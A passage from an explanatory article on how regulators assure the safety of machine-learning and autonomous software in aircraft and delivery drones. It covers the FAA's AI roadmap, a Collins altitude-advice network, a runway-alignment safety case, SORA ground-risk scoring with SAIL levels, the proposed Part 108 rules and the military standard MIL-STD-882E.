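The FAA has begun with individual applications. Its policy, the *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, distinguishes software that has finished learning from software that continues to learn in service, and initial approvals will cover only the first kind, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues.

The clearest example is a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins described the network's purpose, operating conditions, training data and test results, and agreed with the FAA on how such evidence could satisfy the existing rules. It chose this function because an error would do little harm, as the function is at design assurance level D and the pilot can ignore the advice.

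The network is also much easier to check because it replaces a slower conventional algorithm. Engineers can run that algorithm on any flight and compare its answer with the network's, which they could not do for images of driveways. The Collins case therefore shows that a learned component can pass through ordinary approval when a reference answer exists and a person makes the decision, but it doesn't establish much about networks used without either.

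American research reports express more doubt about the existing standards for critical functions. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026) recommends new AI-specific standards and certification processes, and more research on real-time monitoring. It covers work done between September 2021 and September 2024, well before its publication, and its recommendations are not rules.

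A month later came an attempt at level A. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, consider a hypothetical aircraft that uses cameras and neural networks to steer along the runway centreline after touchdown. They organise the safety argument around three properties, which the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative to the usual objectives:

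- Intent: the written description of the system's behaviour matches what people actually want.
- Correctness: the system behaves as described in all foreseeable conditions.
- Innocuity: anything in the system beyond the description does no unacceptable harm.

The approach doesn't require anyone to trace each parameter to a requirement, which is an advantage for neural networks. Innocuity also deals directly with unintended behaviour. But runway alignment is a convenient case for Intent, the first property, because the networks estimate a sideways distance and a heading, which both have a true value. For the drone above the van, Intent would require a satisfactory description of a good landing choice, and organising the evidence differently does not supply one. Paul and colleagues found the results promising but acknowledge that the approach needs more work. The report also states that it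 is not FAA policy.

### Limiting the harm from a drone that fails

Few small drones go through any of this. In Europe and many other places, operators whose flights are too risky for the simplest rules use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), the JARUS method with a target of no more than one death on the ground per million flight hours. The operator first assesses how much damage an out-of-control drone could do, then uses that to determine how reliable the operation must be.

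Version 2.5 of the method scores the ground risk from the drone's size, its speed and the number of people below. A drone up to three metres across, flying at up to 35 m/s over a suburb with 2,000 people per square kilometre, scores 6. Each point represents roughly a factor of ten in risk. A parachute that makes impacts much less deadly can remove one point, and evidence that most people are indoors can remove another, which leaves 4.

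The operator then assesses the chance of meeting other aircraft. This assessment and the ground score together determine one of six levels, from SAIL I to SAIL VI. With little other air traffic, a ground score of 4 leads to SAIL III, which corresponds to losing control about once in 1,000 flight hours. The original score of 6 would have led to SAIL V, or once in 100,000 hours. By lowering the score, the parachute and the roofs have reduced the failure-free flying needed to demonstrate the target from 300,000 hours to 3,000.

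The paperwork shrinks just as much. In Europe, SAIL V requires a type certificate. At SAIL III, the operator has to meet safety objectives for areas such as maintenance, crew training, procedures and the drone's design, but the evidence required is much less demanding. On a route with little air traffic, the system for avoiding other aircraft needs to remove only about a third of the collision risk.

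Manna, an Irish delivery company, and Carbonix, an Australian drone maker, gained SAIL III approvals in 2026. Manna's drones hover at the customer's house and lower the parcel on a line, so they make no landing decision there.

SORA establishes that the expected harm is acceptable even if the drone goes out of control fairly often. A poor decision matters only to the extent that it affects how often the drone goes out of control. This is a sensible way to regulate a two-kilogram drone, and it avoids defining a good decision.

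However, the ground score can understate the risk from bad decisions, because it uses average population density, as if a failing drone came down at random. With 2,000 people per square kilometre, a patch of ten square metres contains 0.02 people on average, so a random crash there would usually hit nobody. A drone that descends onto a driveway without detecting the child standing on it will hit someone almost every time. Errors in choosing or checking a delivery site happen close to people, so an average over the suburb can understate their consequences by a factor of 50. An operator could correct for this by assessing the delivery sites separately from the route.

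In August 2025 the FAA proposed a comparable process for drone flights beyond the operator's sight, under a new Part 108 of its regulations. The proposal would limit most flights to 400 feet and apply stricter conditions over more densely populated areas. Manufacturers would test the drone against standards the FAA had accepted and declare that it complied, instead of obtaining a type certificate.

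The proposal also assumes that software does most of the flying. A flight coordinator could intervene with simple commands, such as to return or land, but would not steer by hand. The quality of the drone's decisions would therefore depend heavily on the industry standards behind the declaration. If those standards specify only a battery reserve, a boundary and a minimum distance from other aircraft, a declaration of compliance will show only that the drone meets those three requirements.

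### A military comparison

The US Department of Defense's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, grades software by how much control it has and how severe a failure could be. Software is in the "autonomous" category if it acts with no possibility of timely intervention. It falls into a less demanding category if an independent safety mechanism has time to intervene.

If an accident could kill someone, software in both categories gets the strictest treatment: analysis of the requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety testing. If the accident would be less severe, the safety mechanism makes detailed analysis of the code unnecessary. The landing software of a drone that could kill a bystander would therefore need all of this analysis and testing even with a monitor, and only several independent safeguards would reduce the requirement.

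This deals with autonomy more directly than DO-178C, whose levels depend on severity, but it still relies on good requirements and readable code.

A military programme that cannot complete the work can instead document the remaining risk and ask a sufficiently senior official to accept it. That makes a named person answerable for fielding the software, but provides no new evidence about the decisions the software will make.
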